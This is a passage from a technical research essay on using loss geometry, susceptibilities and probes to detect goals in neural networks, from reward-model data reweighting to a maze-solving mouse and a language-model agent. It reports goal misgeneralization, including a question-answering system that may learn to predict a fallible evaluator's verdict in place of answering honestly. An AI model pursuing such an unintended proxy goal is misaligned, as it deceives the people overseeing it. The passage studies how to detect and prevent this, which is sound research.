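A narrower claim, that susceptibilities predict the effect of retraining on changed data, is easier to test. The evidence comes from running the calculation in reverse, a method *Patterning* introduced in January 2026. Researchers choose a set of observables and the change they want in their averages. The susceptibilities form a table, χ, of each training example's effect on each observable. To first order, dμ = nβ χ dq, where dq is a small change in the data distribution and dμ is the resulting change in the averages. Solving for dq gives the smallest reweighting of the data that should produce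 the desired change. The researchers then retrain on the reweighted data and check whether the averages change as intended.

One of the experiments used the same small language model as Baker and colleagues. Such models form an *induction circuit*, in which two attention heads work together to continue a repeated phrase by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. The researchers had used susceptibilities to identify the pieces of text most closely tied to this circuit, many of which were later appearances of rare words. They weighted how much those pieces contributed to the training loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models at each weight. At a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At weights of 2 and 4 they formed earlier, and models trained at a weight of 4 often had three, compared with one or sometimes two in ordinary training.

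The responses all go in the predicted direction, although a change from 1 to 0 or to 4 is large. The result for 0 is the least surprising, because a model that gets no credit for continuing repeated phrases is unlikely to learn to continue them. The susceptibilities contributed the choice of text, which was based on the model's responses rather than on a definition of repetition.

Another experiment in *Patterning*, on strings of brackets, shows that predictions can fail. The researchers added data that should have raised the LLC of one kind of solution, but it fell for all solutions. They suggest that the change may have been too large for a first-order calculation.

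*Patterning in Practice* applied the method to a much larger network, a reward model, in September 2026. A reward model learns to score answers from pairs in which one is marked as better. Reward models tend to overvalue length and formatting, and the RM-Bench test measures this by varying the style of correct and incorrect answers. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the better one in its Easy pairs and the worse one in its Hard pairs. The researchers trained Gemma 2 9B, a language model with about 9 billion weights, as a reward model on 74,508 pairs. They used its losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard pairs as observables, and aimed to raise the loss on the Easy pairs and lower it on the others.

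About 5% of the training pairs received negative weights, so the researchers swapped the better and worse answers in those pairs. They then retrained the model with five random seeds.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% | −14.0 |
| RM-Bench Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% | −1.5 |
| RM-Bench Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% | +14.2 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | −1.4 |

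Accuracy on Easy and Hard changed as the researchers intended. They wanted accuracy on Easy to fall because a model can get those pairs right by preferring the longer answer. Accuracy on Normal fell slightly, although they had aimed for a lower loss there. A reweighting based only on answer length did much worse. It pushed accuracy on Hard above accuracy on Easy and lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test, by far more.

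The method also had a side effect. Accuracy in the Easy pairs fell by 44.1 points on harmless questions that sound alarming. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the worse answer was a short refusal and the better one was at least twice as long. The method had reduced the influence of these pairs, so the model learned less from them that refusing can be wrong. When the researchers reset the weights of these pairs to 1 and retrained, the drop shrank to 13.3 points and the gain on Hard remained.

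These results support using susceptibilities to choose a direction for changing the data, but they are weaker evidence that the predictions are accurate. The calculation called for changes in loss about as large as the losses themselves, well beyond the range in which a first-order formula should hold. *Patterning in Practice* uses the formula only to choose a direction, and describes its success at this strength as an empirical finding. The researchers also chose the target and the strength after trying several, and used RM-Bench both to set the target and to score the result. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, before any retraining.

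The same weights worked on other networks without new susceptibilities. They raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points for the 2-billion-weight version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 for the 27-billion version, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different family. Much of what the susceptibilities measured therefore belongs to the training pairs and to how this family of models learns from them. That is useful for improving the data, but it is another sign that the measurement mostly concerns learning rather than the goal of one particular network.

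None of these experiments involved the changes that matter most to the causal definition, because all the networks learned from fixed data that their outputs couldn't affect. The mouse on ice would allow a direct test. An experimenter could compute the susceptibility of its choices to reversed ice, train new networks on several mixtures of normal and reversed ice, and find the share of reversed ice at which the susceptibility no longer predicts the new networks' choices.

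## Loss geometry while a policy learns to reach a goal

A network trained by reward produces its own data, because its moves determine what happens in each episode. Elliott and colleagues trained such networks to steer the mouse in the open grid and estimated the LLC repeatedly during training. The cheese could be in any cell in a fraction α of the episodes and was in the top-left corner in the rest.

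### From moving up and left to finding the cheese

The network has about 200,000 weights. Most of its layers are convolutional, meaning they scan the picture with small filters. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a *policy gradient* method that makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. For each update, 9,600 copies of the grid ran in parallel for 64 moves each. A full run had 8,138 updates, or about 5 billion moves.

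They set α to 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, and the discount factor, which multiplies the reward once for each extra step, to 0.97, 0.98 or 0.99. They trained 14 or 15 networks for each of the twelve combinations, varying only the random seed.

The policies changed in rapid transitions separated by long periods of little change. An untrained network moves the mouse at random. It soon reaches phase 1, in which the mouse goes up or left with equal probability whatever the picture shows, even when the mouse is against a wall. In phase 2, the mouse takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on such a path. In phase 3, it takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever the cheese is.

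The mouse's average reward rises with each phase. If the cheese is in the top-left corner and the mouse starts ten cells to its right, the mouse needs 20 moves on average in phase 1, because half its moves run into the wall, and ten in phase 2. But a phase 2 mouse never moves down or right, and when the cheese can be anywhere, the cheese is above the mouse, to its left, or both in only 29% of arrangements. At α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, working through all the arrangements gives an average reward of 0.49 for phase 2 and 0.86 for phase 3.

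To detect the phases automatically, Elliott and colleagues treated a policy as a list of 58,080 probabilities, four for each arrangement. They counted a network as in a phase if the distance from its list to the nearest policy of that phase was less than 15% of the maximum. Varying the cutoff between 8% and 16% changed the typical time from phase 2 to phase 3 by at most about 25%, but lengthened the time from phase 1 to phase 2 by up to 43%.

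Networks stayed in phase 1 much longer when the discount factor was higher. According to a formula that Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs, at α = 0.4 the transition to phase 2 took about 600 updates with a discount factor of 0.97, 850 with 0.98 and 1,600 with 0.99. This agrees with the free energy formula, in which a smaller difference in regret delays a transition. The mouse in the top row gains 0.15 by not bumping into the wall if the factor is 0.98, but only 0.09 if it is 0.99. The effect of α is harder to explain. Elliott and colleagues expected a larger α to give networks more reason to leave phase 1, but in the fitted formula each increase of 0.1 delays the transition by about 69 updates. With a large α and a discount factor of 0.99, networks skipped phase 2 entirely.

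### The LLC in each phase

To estimate the LLC, Elliott and colleagues trained 25 networks with α = 0.6 and a discount factor of 0.98, the combination most likely to produce both transitions. They made estimates at six points in each phase.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation | Average rise in regret while sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goes up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 | 0.03 |
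| 2 | Goes to the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 | 0.13 |
| 3 | Goes to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 | 0.33 |

The LLC estimates rose sharply at each transition, just as regret fell, a pattern Elliott and colleagues call "opposing staircases". They tested whether the LLC merely reflects the size of the weights or is regret on a different scale. The weights grew steadily throughout training, so their size doesn't explain the steps. In the 23 runs that showed all three phases, the LLC changed by a different amount per unit of regret at each transition (p = 0.0001), so it isn't just regret rescaled.

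The last column of the table gives the average rise in regret from the trained policy to the sampled networks, which is the estimate divided by nβ, here 1,000. Networks sampled around a phase 3 network earned about 0.33 less than it did, on average. A phase 2 policy earns 0.37 less, so the typical sampled network was almost as bad at finding cheese as one that only heads for the corner. The LLC is defined in the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero, and a loss of this size is far from that limit. The estimates are therefore better read as a measure of how easily random changes of a certain size spoil the policy, and they still clearly increase from phase to phase.

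### Complexity is not a sign of a goal

A low LLC doesn't indicate that a network has a simple goal. The reward "reach the cheese" fully accounts for the phase 3 policy and is about as short as a description of a goal can be, yet phase 3 has the highest LLC. The LLC is lowest in phase 1, when the mouse has something closer to a habit than a goal.

The likely reason is that the LLC also reflects everything the network needs to do to pursue the goal. In phase 1 the network can ignore the picture, so many changes to its weights make no difference. In phase 3 it has to locate the mouse and the cheese and compare their positions, and damage to any of these steps lowers the reward. The description of the reward includes none of these steps. A high LLC doesn't indicate a goal either, as the network with memorized moves shows.

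In every run, the LLC estimate gradually fell during phase 3, late in training, while the mouse's policy and its regret stayed almost the same. Elliott and colleagues conclude that training was producing simpler representations of the policy. If so, the LLC can't be a function of behaviour alone.

Part of the fall may occur because the network becomes more certain of its moves, which can happen without any visible change in the mouse's route. If the probability of a wrong move falls from 1% to 0.1%, the same small change in the network's output alters that probability only about a tenth as much. Regret then rises more slowly as the weights move, and the estimate falls, even if the network works out its moves in the same way. The experiment is therefore only suggestive, but the small network with loss u²v⁴ already proves the general point.

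A rise or fall in the LLC doesn't show whether a network has learned a more general solution either. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. Such a network often memorizes its training examples first and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones, a delay known as *grokking*. In that analysis the general rule has the lower LLC, whereas in the grid the more general policy has the higher one. The results differ because memorizing and the general rule both fit the training examples almost perfectly, so complexity determines which one the network settles on. In the grid, the phase 3 policy is more complex but also gets more reward.

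### Whether training follows the posterior

The theory describes how a posterior changes as data accumulate, and no theorem shows that gradient training behaves the same way. Elliott and colleagues therefore tested only qualitative predictions, namely that regret should fall in steps and that the LLC should rise at each step. The stepwise fall in regret is weak evidence for the theory, because researchers had already seen learning in stages in other reinforcement learning systems. The experiment also supports the prediction about the LLC, which is more specific.

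A rough calculation suggests that the theory would do worse at predicting when the steps occur. Elliott and colleagues propose matching n to the number of episodes used in training. Taking the table's estimates at face value, phase 3's LLC is 203 higher than phase 2's, and its regret is 0.37 lower. At β = 1, the posterior should favor phase 3 after about 4,600 episodes, which is fewer than a single update uses. But in the run they describe in most detail, the network was still in phase 2 after 2,000 updates, or about 19 million episodes. The calculation ignores the formula's smaller terms, and a β thousands of times smaller would remove the discrepancy, so it doesn't refute the theory. It does mean that we can't use these LLC estimates to predict when a network will start to seek the cheese. Cullen and colleagues warn against equating sample size with training time. In grokking, for example,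 the data stay fixed while the network moves from one solution to another.

In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) invites other mathematicians to study which algorithm training selects from the many that fit the training data. The experiment covers only one small, deterministic grid without internal walls, one architecture and one training method. Determinism matters because it guarantees that the main theorem's assumption about regret holds, and Elliott and colleagues say that relaxing this assumption will take new techniques.

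### When the corner and the cheese tie

At α = 0, the policy that seeks the corner and the policy that seeks the cheese both have zero regret, so only a difference in complexity can make the posterior favor one over the other. The table's estimates can't be used to determine which is simpler, because they come from networks measured at α = 0.6, where the two policies earn different rewards.

Elliott and colleagues also estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner, for networks trained on both kinds of episode. Phases 2 and 3 have the same regret on these episodes, but the estimate often jumped or began to change faster when a network moved from phase 2 to phase 3, so it sometimes revealed a change that regret on these episodes could not. However, the estimates varied too much within and between runs to show which policy is simpler. A jump also shows only that something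 in the network has changed, not that the mouse has started to seek the cheese.

In practice, networks trained with the cheese always in the corner learn to go to the corner. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralization* and define it with the agent–device comparison. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns little reward in a new environment while the agent model still explains its behaviour better than the device model does. They suggest that training favours unintended goals that are simpler for the network to learn or that provide reward more often. The LLC offers a way to measure how simple a goal is to learn.

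Such a measure would be useful because description length doesn't always distinguish candidate goals. In another of their experiments, a mouse learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Offered a yellow gem and a red line instead, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. "Reach the yellow thing" and "reach the line" are about equally short, so the preference for colour must come from the network and its training. An LLC computed on the training mazes could in principle differ between the two solutions.

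*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that a system may misgeneralize if its training environment doesn't distinguish between two goals. For example, a question-answering system scored by a fallible evaluator may learn to predict the evaluator's verdict instead of answering honestly. This can happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, because both goals then earn the same score.

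Training can produce a policy that pursues an unintended goal even if that policy earns slightly less reward than the best one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* calls an arrangement *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the unintended goal does badly on the intended one. Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese that is usually in the corner of a maze, 1% of training episodes are distinguishing, and no episode earns more than 1. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best reward could end with this policy. The paper's theorem establishes that this can happen, but not which near-optimal policy training will find. In experiments, the corner goal persisted until about 10% of the training mazes were distinguishing. In a similar task, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough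 to prevent the mouse from learning to seek the dish.

The posterior does favour some near-optimal policies over others. With any positive share of distinguishing episodes, seeking the cheese has lower regret, so the posterior should eventually favour it given enough data. Suppose that seeking the cheese has an LLC higher by 30 and that each distinguishing episode adds 0.5 to a corner-seeker's regret. The posterior would then switch to favouring the cheese-seeker after about 5,100 episodes if 10% are distinguishing, and after about 67,000 if 1% are. This prediction is testable, but the available evidence only partly supports it. In the task with the dish, training for substantially longer made networks only slightly less likely to misgeneralize, so gradient training may keep producing the simpler policy long after the posterior would favour the other one.

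The paper's remedy is to concentrate training on arrangements where the current policy has high regret, which an adversary searches for. If a policy comes within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, it is within ε of the best average reward on any mixture of the available arrangements. The most capable adversary tested, which could edit mazes and had access to the best attainable reward, prevented misgeneralization even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing. But if the cheese is always in the corner and the adversary can't move it, no distinguishing mazes are available for training.

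The order of training may also affect an agent's goal. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes agents that learn to pursue one object, or first one and then another, and proposes that a few hidden variables, which change predictably during training, determine what they pursue in new situations. The posterior for a fixed set of episodes is the same in any order, so if an agent's goal depends on the order, the posterior alone can't predict it.

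### Choosing between algorithms with equal loss

*Patterning* includes an experiment that changes complexity to break a tie between two rules that fit the training data equally well. Small transformers learn to recognize correctly nested strings of brackets. The training data contain no strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, such as ")(", so a network can score perfectly either by checking the nesting or by counting the brackets. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which rule it has learned, because only a network that counts accepts them.

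On the original data, most of 100 networks learned to count, and average accuracy on the omitted strings was 31%. The researchers then used susceptibilities to find training strings that would raise the LLC of one solution more than that of the other. One type was a correctly nested string with two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject such strings, so the two solutions still have equal loss when more of them are added. Adding them raised the estimated LLC of networks that checked the nesting and hardly changed that of networks that counted. When the researchers trained 100 new networks on the enriched data, all learned to count, and accuracy fell to 0.4%.

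The second type of string was meant to make counting more complex, but it lowered the LLC of every network, with the largest drop in networks that checked the nesting. Accuracy rose to 49.7%, so the change had the desired effect, but not by making counting more complex. With both types of string, training moved towards the solution whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's, which is good evidence that complexity influences which solution a network learns.

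However, the split on the original data is hard to reconcile with a posterior at large n. With 100,000 training strings, odds of about two to one would require the LLCs of the two solutions to differ by less than 0.1, ignoring the formula's smaller terms. A difference of 5 would give odds of about 10²⁵ to one. The random starting weights and the order of the data probably also affect which rule a network learns.

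An equivalent experiment with the mouse would keep the cheese in the corner and vary only where the mouse starts. If some starting cells raised the LLC of corner-seeking more than the LLC of cheese-seeking, using those cells more often in training might produce a mouse that seeks cheese, even if it never saw cheese outside the corner. Elliott and colleagues propose adjusting the starting arrangements in this way to promote desirable behaviour.

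### What behaviour in training can rule out

On their own, records of a system's behaviour in training support only limited conclusions about its behaviour elsewhere, whatever method we use. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate these limits for an agent that chooses whatever its own model of the world predicts will work best. They assume that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the training environment and that we know what it is trying to achieve.

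Their example is a system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In training, 40% of patients have a certain blood pressure, and at that level A works for all of them and B for half. Suppose a second drug brings every patient to this level. Nobody has seen how the treatments work at that level in the other 60%, so A's overall success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and B's from 20% to 80%. The system might believe that A is better by up to 80 percentage points, or that B is better by up to 40. Both beliefs are consistent with everything it has done, so we can't rule out either choice.

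The range narrows if the new situation was common in training. Suppose 90% of patients had that blood pressure level, and A worked for 80% of them and B for 20%. After the change, A's success rate would be between 72% and 82% and B's between 18% and 28%, so we could be sure the system would choose A. But Bellot and colleagues prove that we can't rule out any decision if we know only that something about the environment will change, not how.

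Uncertainty about the goal widens the limits further. Suppose the system's own idea of a successful treatment agrees with ours in at least 90% of the cases we count as successes. In the original example, the system might then favour A by up to 82 points or B by up to 64. If we know nothing about how its idea of success relates to ours, it might favour either by up to 100 points, and we can learn nothing from its past behaviour about what it will choose.

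The mouse trained with the cheese always in the corner is an extreme case, because its training record is compatible with any behaviour when the cheese is elsewhere. With the weights, we can run the network on new arrangements, but only those we can think of and build.

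## Whether goals can be found in the network's internal structure

If we can't think of every arrangement that would expose a network's goal, we can examine how the network chooses its moves. Some accounts define having a goal by how a system makes such choices. The most demanding requires a representation of a target (such as the cheese's position), a world model that predicts where each move leads, and a process that uses these predictions to choose the move that best serves the target. Rajcic and Søgaard associate the search for goals inside a system with belief–desire–intention theories in philosophy, on which an agent's reasons are internal states that cause its actions. Dennett's intentional stance doesn't require such states, as long as attributing them predicts what the system does.

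An account of goal-directedness could also require less than an explicit representation of the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard cite a study of real mice whose brains encoded how far they had progressed through a task. Such a mouse can reach its goal reliably without representing it explicitly.

### Three networks with the same moves

Three networks could make identical moves in the open grid but choose them in different ways. The first, a table, stores a separate move for each of the 14,520 arrangements. The second, a comparer, reads the positions of the mouse and the cheese and moves to reduce the difference. The third, a planner, predicts which cell each move would lead to, works out how far that cell is from the cheese, and picks the move with the shortest remaining distance. Only the planner meets the demanding account. The comparer represents a target but makes no predictions, and the table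 neither represents a target nor makes predictions.

MEG, the agent–device comparison and Kosoy's measure use only a network's policy, so each gives the table, the comparer and the planner the same score. If there were walls inside the grid, the comparer would get stuck behind them, but a planner whose predictions accounted for walls could find a way round. Even without walls, the networks' internal differences could matter when their weights change. Further training could alter the table's moves one arrangement at a time, whereas a small change to the planner's representation of the target could redirect it in every arrangement.

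Loss geometry could in principle reveal this difference. Suppose the shared policy is slightly random, and the loss measures how far a network's move probabilities are from that policy's across all the arrangements. The table has three free probabilities for each arrangement, since the four must sum to one. The data constrain each separately, so the table's LLC is 3 × 14,520 / 2 = 21,780. A comparer with 50 weights has an LLC of at most 25. The figures would be different for one large network that could implement either solution, but the two solutions could still have equal loss and unequal LLCs. But the lower LLC wouldn't show that the network represents the cheese's position.

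### What the theorems about Turing machines prove

The theory is most exact for *Turing machines*, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape. Each machine follows a table of rules that gives the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move for every combination of internal state and symbol being read. This table has no weights to vary smoothly, so *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2026) replaces each entry with a probability distribution over possible entries. A universal machine, which runs other machines from their written rules, then has some chance of misreading each entry. An ordinary machine is the special case in which every misreading has probability zero.

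The loss in their analysis is

H(w) = Σ_x q(x) · P(wrong answer on x)²,

where q(x) is the frequency of input x. A machine that answers every input correctly has zero loss. Murfet and Troiani prove that the curvature of the loss around such a machine is

½ ∂²H/∂w_i∂w_j = average over x of g_i(x) g_j(x).

Here w_i measures how likely error i is, and g_i(x) counts the ways a single error of that kind makes the answer to x wrong. The second-derivative term for two errors is nonzero if both can cause wrong answers on the same input, and zero otherwise. Higher derivatives depend similarly on combinations of several errors.

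One worked example is a machine that checks whether a string of As and Bs contains an A, run for two steps on each of the six strings of one or two letters. Its rules allow 30 kinds of error, and 24 of these never change an answer when they occur alone. Two combinations of the other six also leave the loss flat to second order, so the loss curves in only four of 30 directions. One of the four is the error that sends the machine back to rejecting after it has seen an A and accepted.

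Tolerating errors lowers a machine's LLC. If only the 24 harmless kinds of error can occur, the LLC is at most 6, half the LLC of a quadratic loss in 24 weights. Two machines that answer every input correctly have equal loss on every dataset, so with enough data the posterior favours the one with the lower LLC.

This result depends on how the errors enter. Murfet and Troiani imagine a universal machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the result instead of running that part. Any structure in the skipped part would then not affect the geometry. They point out that nobody has a general definition of a program's internal structure, so their evidence consists of examples. They present the extension to neural networks as a hypothesis. In a network, the architecture determines how a change in the weights disturbs the computation, so the same algorithm could have a different geometry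 in another architecture.

Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability for Turing Machines*, prove two theorems about susceptibilities in this setting. They arrange the susceptibilities in a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each entry in the rules. The observable for an entry, φ_C, is the loss when that entry varies and all the others keep their correct values.

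Their first theorem concerns machines that keep accepted and rejected inputs apart. In such a machine, the states after the first fall into two groups, and accepted inputs pass only through one group while rejected inputs pass only through the other. Take an accepted input x and a rule C for a state that only rejected inputs visit. Changing C alone can't affect the answer to x, so one term in the covariance vanishes, leaving

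χ = ⟨φ_C⟩⟨h_x²⟩ + Cov[φ_C, H],

where h_x is the probability of a wrong answer on x. The first part is a number for the rule times a number for the input, and the second depends only on the rule. Every column in this block of the matrix is therefore a mixture of the same two columns, which means that the block has rank at most 2. The proof assumes that a rule the machine never consults can't affect the result, and Snikkers and colleagues show that their universal machines satisfy this.

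The second theorem concerns symmetry. If relabelling a machine's symbols and states leaves its rules unchanged, then the matching rearrangement of rows and columns leaves its susceptibilities unchanged. This requires that the inputs, the prior and the universal machine also treat the relabelled items alike.

The test of the theorems used simple machines with five states that only read and always move right. The task was to accept strings of As and Bs that contain an A, and strings of 0s and 1s that contain a 0. Of about 30.5 billion possible machines, 18,980,499 gave the right answer on all 28 test strings. Standardizing the rules that each machine never used left 38,019 distinct machines. A machine in this set kept its paths apart exactly when some grouping of its states gave blocks of rank at most 2. The theorem guarantees that separate paths imply low rank, but the converse is an observation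 about these machines.

All 38,019 machines give the same outputs on the test strings, so the susceptibilities detected something that those outputs don't contain. For machines this simple, running them and listing the states they visit would give the same information. The experiment is useful because the correct answer is known, which is rarely true of a neural network. The rank theorem would be hard to extend to neural networks because most weights affect the output at least slightly for most inputs. The theorems also don't concern goals. The machines recognise strings and have no environment to act on, and neither separate paths nor symmetry amounts to a target, a world model or a plan.

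### Patterns and circuits in language models

Similar measurements in neural networks have found components with different roles. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) tracked the weight-refined LLC of each attention head in a two-layer transformer throughout training. The curves began alike, then diverged into distinct shapes for different types of head. The paper also computed LLCs for particular kinds of data, which showed how heads specialized. The equivalent for an agent would be to measure a component on one kind of episode at a time, such as episodes where the cheese is far from the corner.

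*Towards Spectroscopy* found 510 clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million weights. It measured how the model's attention heads respond when each of 780,000 tokens in context becomes slightly more common in the data, then grouped tokens with similar responses. One cluster contains decimal points and another contains full stops at the ends of statements, although the character is the same. Asterisks that mean multiplication are also clustered separately from those that mark emphasis. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, a quite different method that breaks a network's activity into parts that people can often interpret.

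The theory behind the clusters explains why they don't amount to goals. Two tokens have similar susceptibilities if they follow their contexts for similar reasons, as measured by patterns in the data, and the model has learned those patterns. In the mouse's grid, a cluster might contain all the arrangements with the cheese above the mouse. This would show that the network handles those arrangements in the same way, but a comparer and a planner might both group them like this.

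Ji and colleagues tested whether geometry picks out the components that carry a known computation. Pythia-1B has 144 components of the kind they studied, and they examined all of them at 154 points in training. The task was to predict closing brackets in nested strings. They identified, without using geometry, a circuit of 26 components that reads each bracket, tracks which brackets are open, finds the type that must close next and produces it. When they removed the part of the network's activity that records the open brackets, accuracy on closing brackets fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing random parts of the same size left it at about 60%.

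They then compared the curvature of the loss in each component's weights with the effect of *ablating* the component (setting its output to zero). For each component, they tested whether curvature and ablation effect changed together from one saved copy of the model to the next, after controlling for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The median partial rank correlation across components was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the correlation was positive for 97% of components.

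Most of this agreement comes from a trend shared across the model. Pairing each component's curvature with the median ablation effect of all 144 components gave a correlation of 0.50, almost as high as pairing it with the component's own effect. The correlation was nearly the same inside the circuit (0.56) as outside it (0.49), so it doesn't identify the components that matter for brackets.

Counting the directions with curvature above a threshold gave a more specific measure. Changes in this count had a correlation of 0.40 with a component's own ablation effect and 0.13 with the model's median. For the 26 circuit components, however, the correlation with their own ablation effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components became more important because their effects grew along directions that were already constrained, which doesn't change the count.

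The eight attention heads in the first layer act as backups for one another. The sum of their curvatures correlated with the sum of the effects of removing them one at a time (0.71), but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). At the end of training, LLC estimates ranked the components much as ablation did (0.64), but the correlation fell to 0.16 when the inputs were brackets in natural text.

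Even a perfect correlation would not show what a component computes. Ji and colleagues could say that their circuit tracks brackets because they already knew the algorithm and had intervened on its variables. They think geometry's advantage is that a computer can repeat the measurements for every component and checkpoint, whereas researchers have to work out each circuit by hand. Geometry might therefore show researchers where and when to look for a goal, but they would still have to check whether what formed there was one.

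### Decoding a goal's location

In *probing*, researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict a specific quantity, such as the position of the cheese, from a network's *activations* (the values its units take while it processes an input). They have to choose the quantity and label the examples, so a probe requires a description of the environment as well as the weights.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applies this method to GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI. The model received a complete grid as text, with one token per cell, and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. It could reason in words before each move. The grids ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells and in layout from open floor to mazes.

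The model's choices depended on the difficulty of the route and not on incidental features of the layout. Reflecting or rotating a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs.

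The researchers then trained a probe to predict what each cell contained from activations recorded just before the model began to reason. A probe with a hidden layer was right for about 70% of cells. In 11 × 11 grids it was right for 75.7%, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. It identified the goal square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, but tended to label neighbouring squares as the goal too. Its top prediction for the goal's position was on average less than two steps from the true one, even in the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the probe's overall accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

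Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the model's reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after it, compared with 25% for guessing. With the earlier activations, it got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The researchers infer that reasoning shifts what the model represents from a broad picture of the grid and a longer plan towards the next move.

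Predicting each move separately is weak evidence of a plan, however, because a route to a goal often repeats a direction. A probe that detected only that the goal was far to the right could predict several moves correctly. The researchers tested larger versions of the probe to check whether the probe itself was solving the maze. If it had been, the largest version should have done best, but the middle-sized one did. This makes it less likely that the probe worked out whole routes, but it could still have used the general direction of the goal.

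On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right if the decoded map had been accurate, which suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal using an inaccurate map of the grid. But some wrong moves would fit an inaccurate map by chance, so the map probably explains fewer mistakes than this figure suggests. Across all moves, the model's choices fitted the real grid slightly more often than the decoded one (about 87% compared with 82.5%).

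None of this shows that the model uses the decoded information to choose its moves. The prompt contains the goal's position, so the activations should contain some trace of it. Probes can even succeed on an untrained network. Ji and colleagues probed Pythia-1B before any training, and their probe explained 86% of the variation in the nesting depth of brackets. The position of a wall can also be decoded to some extent, so decoding a position doesn't show that the model is trying to reach it.

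Intervening on the network is a better test, because if it uses a representation of the target, changing that representation should change where it goes. The researchers tried this by copying in activations from a grid where the agent or the goal was in another place. The network's moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing everything the network has computed about the grid is close to giving it a different grid, and replacing everything at the last token is close to replacing its answer, so neither result locates a goal in the computation between the grid and the answer. The researchers call these experiments preliminary and leave open whether the representation causes the network's moves.

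Interventions worked better on the maze-solving network that goes to the cheese in only some mazes. Researchers found eleven channels, each a map of activity across the picture, that tracked the cheese's position. By editing these channels, they could partly control where the mouse went. This is evidence that the network represents a target and that this representation influences its behaviour, but it doesn't show that the network predicts the consequences of its moves. In 2025, Bush et al. and Taufeeque et al. reported signs of forward planning in other kinds of network. To show that such a plan guides behaviour, researchers would need to edit it and see the network follow the altered plan.

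### Whether the answer depends on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard think the search for goals in a network's internal structure rests on a mistake. They argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because every measurement shows how well a system fits a particular model of agents and goals, and that someone who probes for intentions will therefore find them.

Their main argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece of cheese, or any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want the cheese now or be content to claim it for later. One can always add another condition to a description of the mouse's goal, and it is hard to say in general whether the mouse is pursuing the goal with or without that condition. A probe for cheese has the same problem, because whoever labels its examples has already decided what counts as cheese.

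Experiments can answer some of these questions. If the researcher replaces the cheese with a different food and the mouse no longer goes to it, the mouse's goal was not simply to eat. For the purpose of prediction, two descriptions that agree in every possible situation differ only in wording. But researchers can run only a finite number of experiments, so some competing descriptions will always fit the results equally well.

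A measurement can depend on a choice of description without being arbitrary. An object's speed depends on the reference frame, but it has a definite value once we choose one. Likewise, MEG has a definite value once someone specifies the utility function, the variables and the environment. Rajcic and Søgaard could accept this, since they allow that such measures are useful tools if researchers state their assumptions. Their objection then applies to anyone who reports a network's goal without saying which candidate goals and situations they considered.

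As they point out, one goal can have many implementations, which is a serious problem for a universal test. The table, the comparer and the planner all take the mouse to the cheese, yet they could have very different LLCs. So no particular LLC or fixed pattern of susceptibilities can serve as a general test for seeking cheese. Researchers can still find out how one particular network does it, as the work on the maze-solving network shows.

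Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges when agents interact in realistic simulations, where researchers can observe features such as persistence without attributing mental states. They acknowledge that the way people use AI systems keeps changing, which weakens this proposal. A simulation that is realistic today may not cover the situations in which an unwanted goal would matter.

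### An experiment to test what geometry adds

Ji and colleagues asked whether the results of geometric analysis match those of interventions. A harder question for finding goals is whether geometry can be used to predict anything that probes and interventions miss. The mouse's grid is small enough to test this with existing methods.

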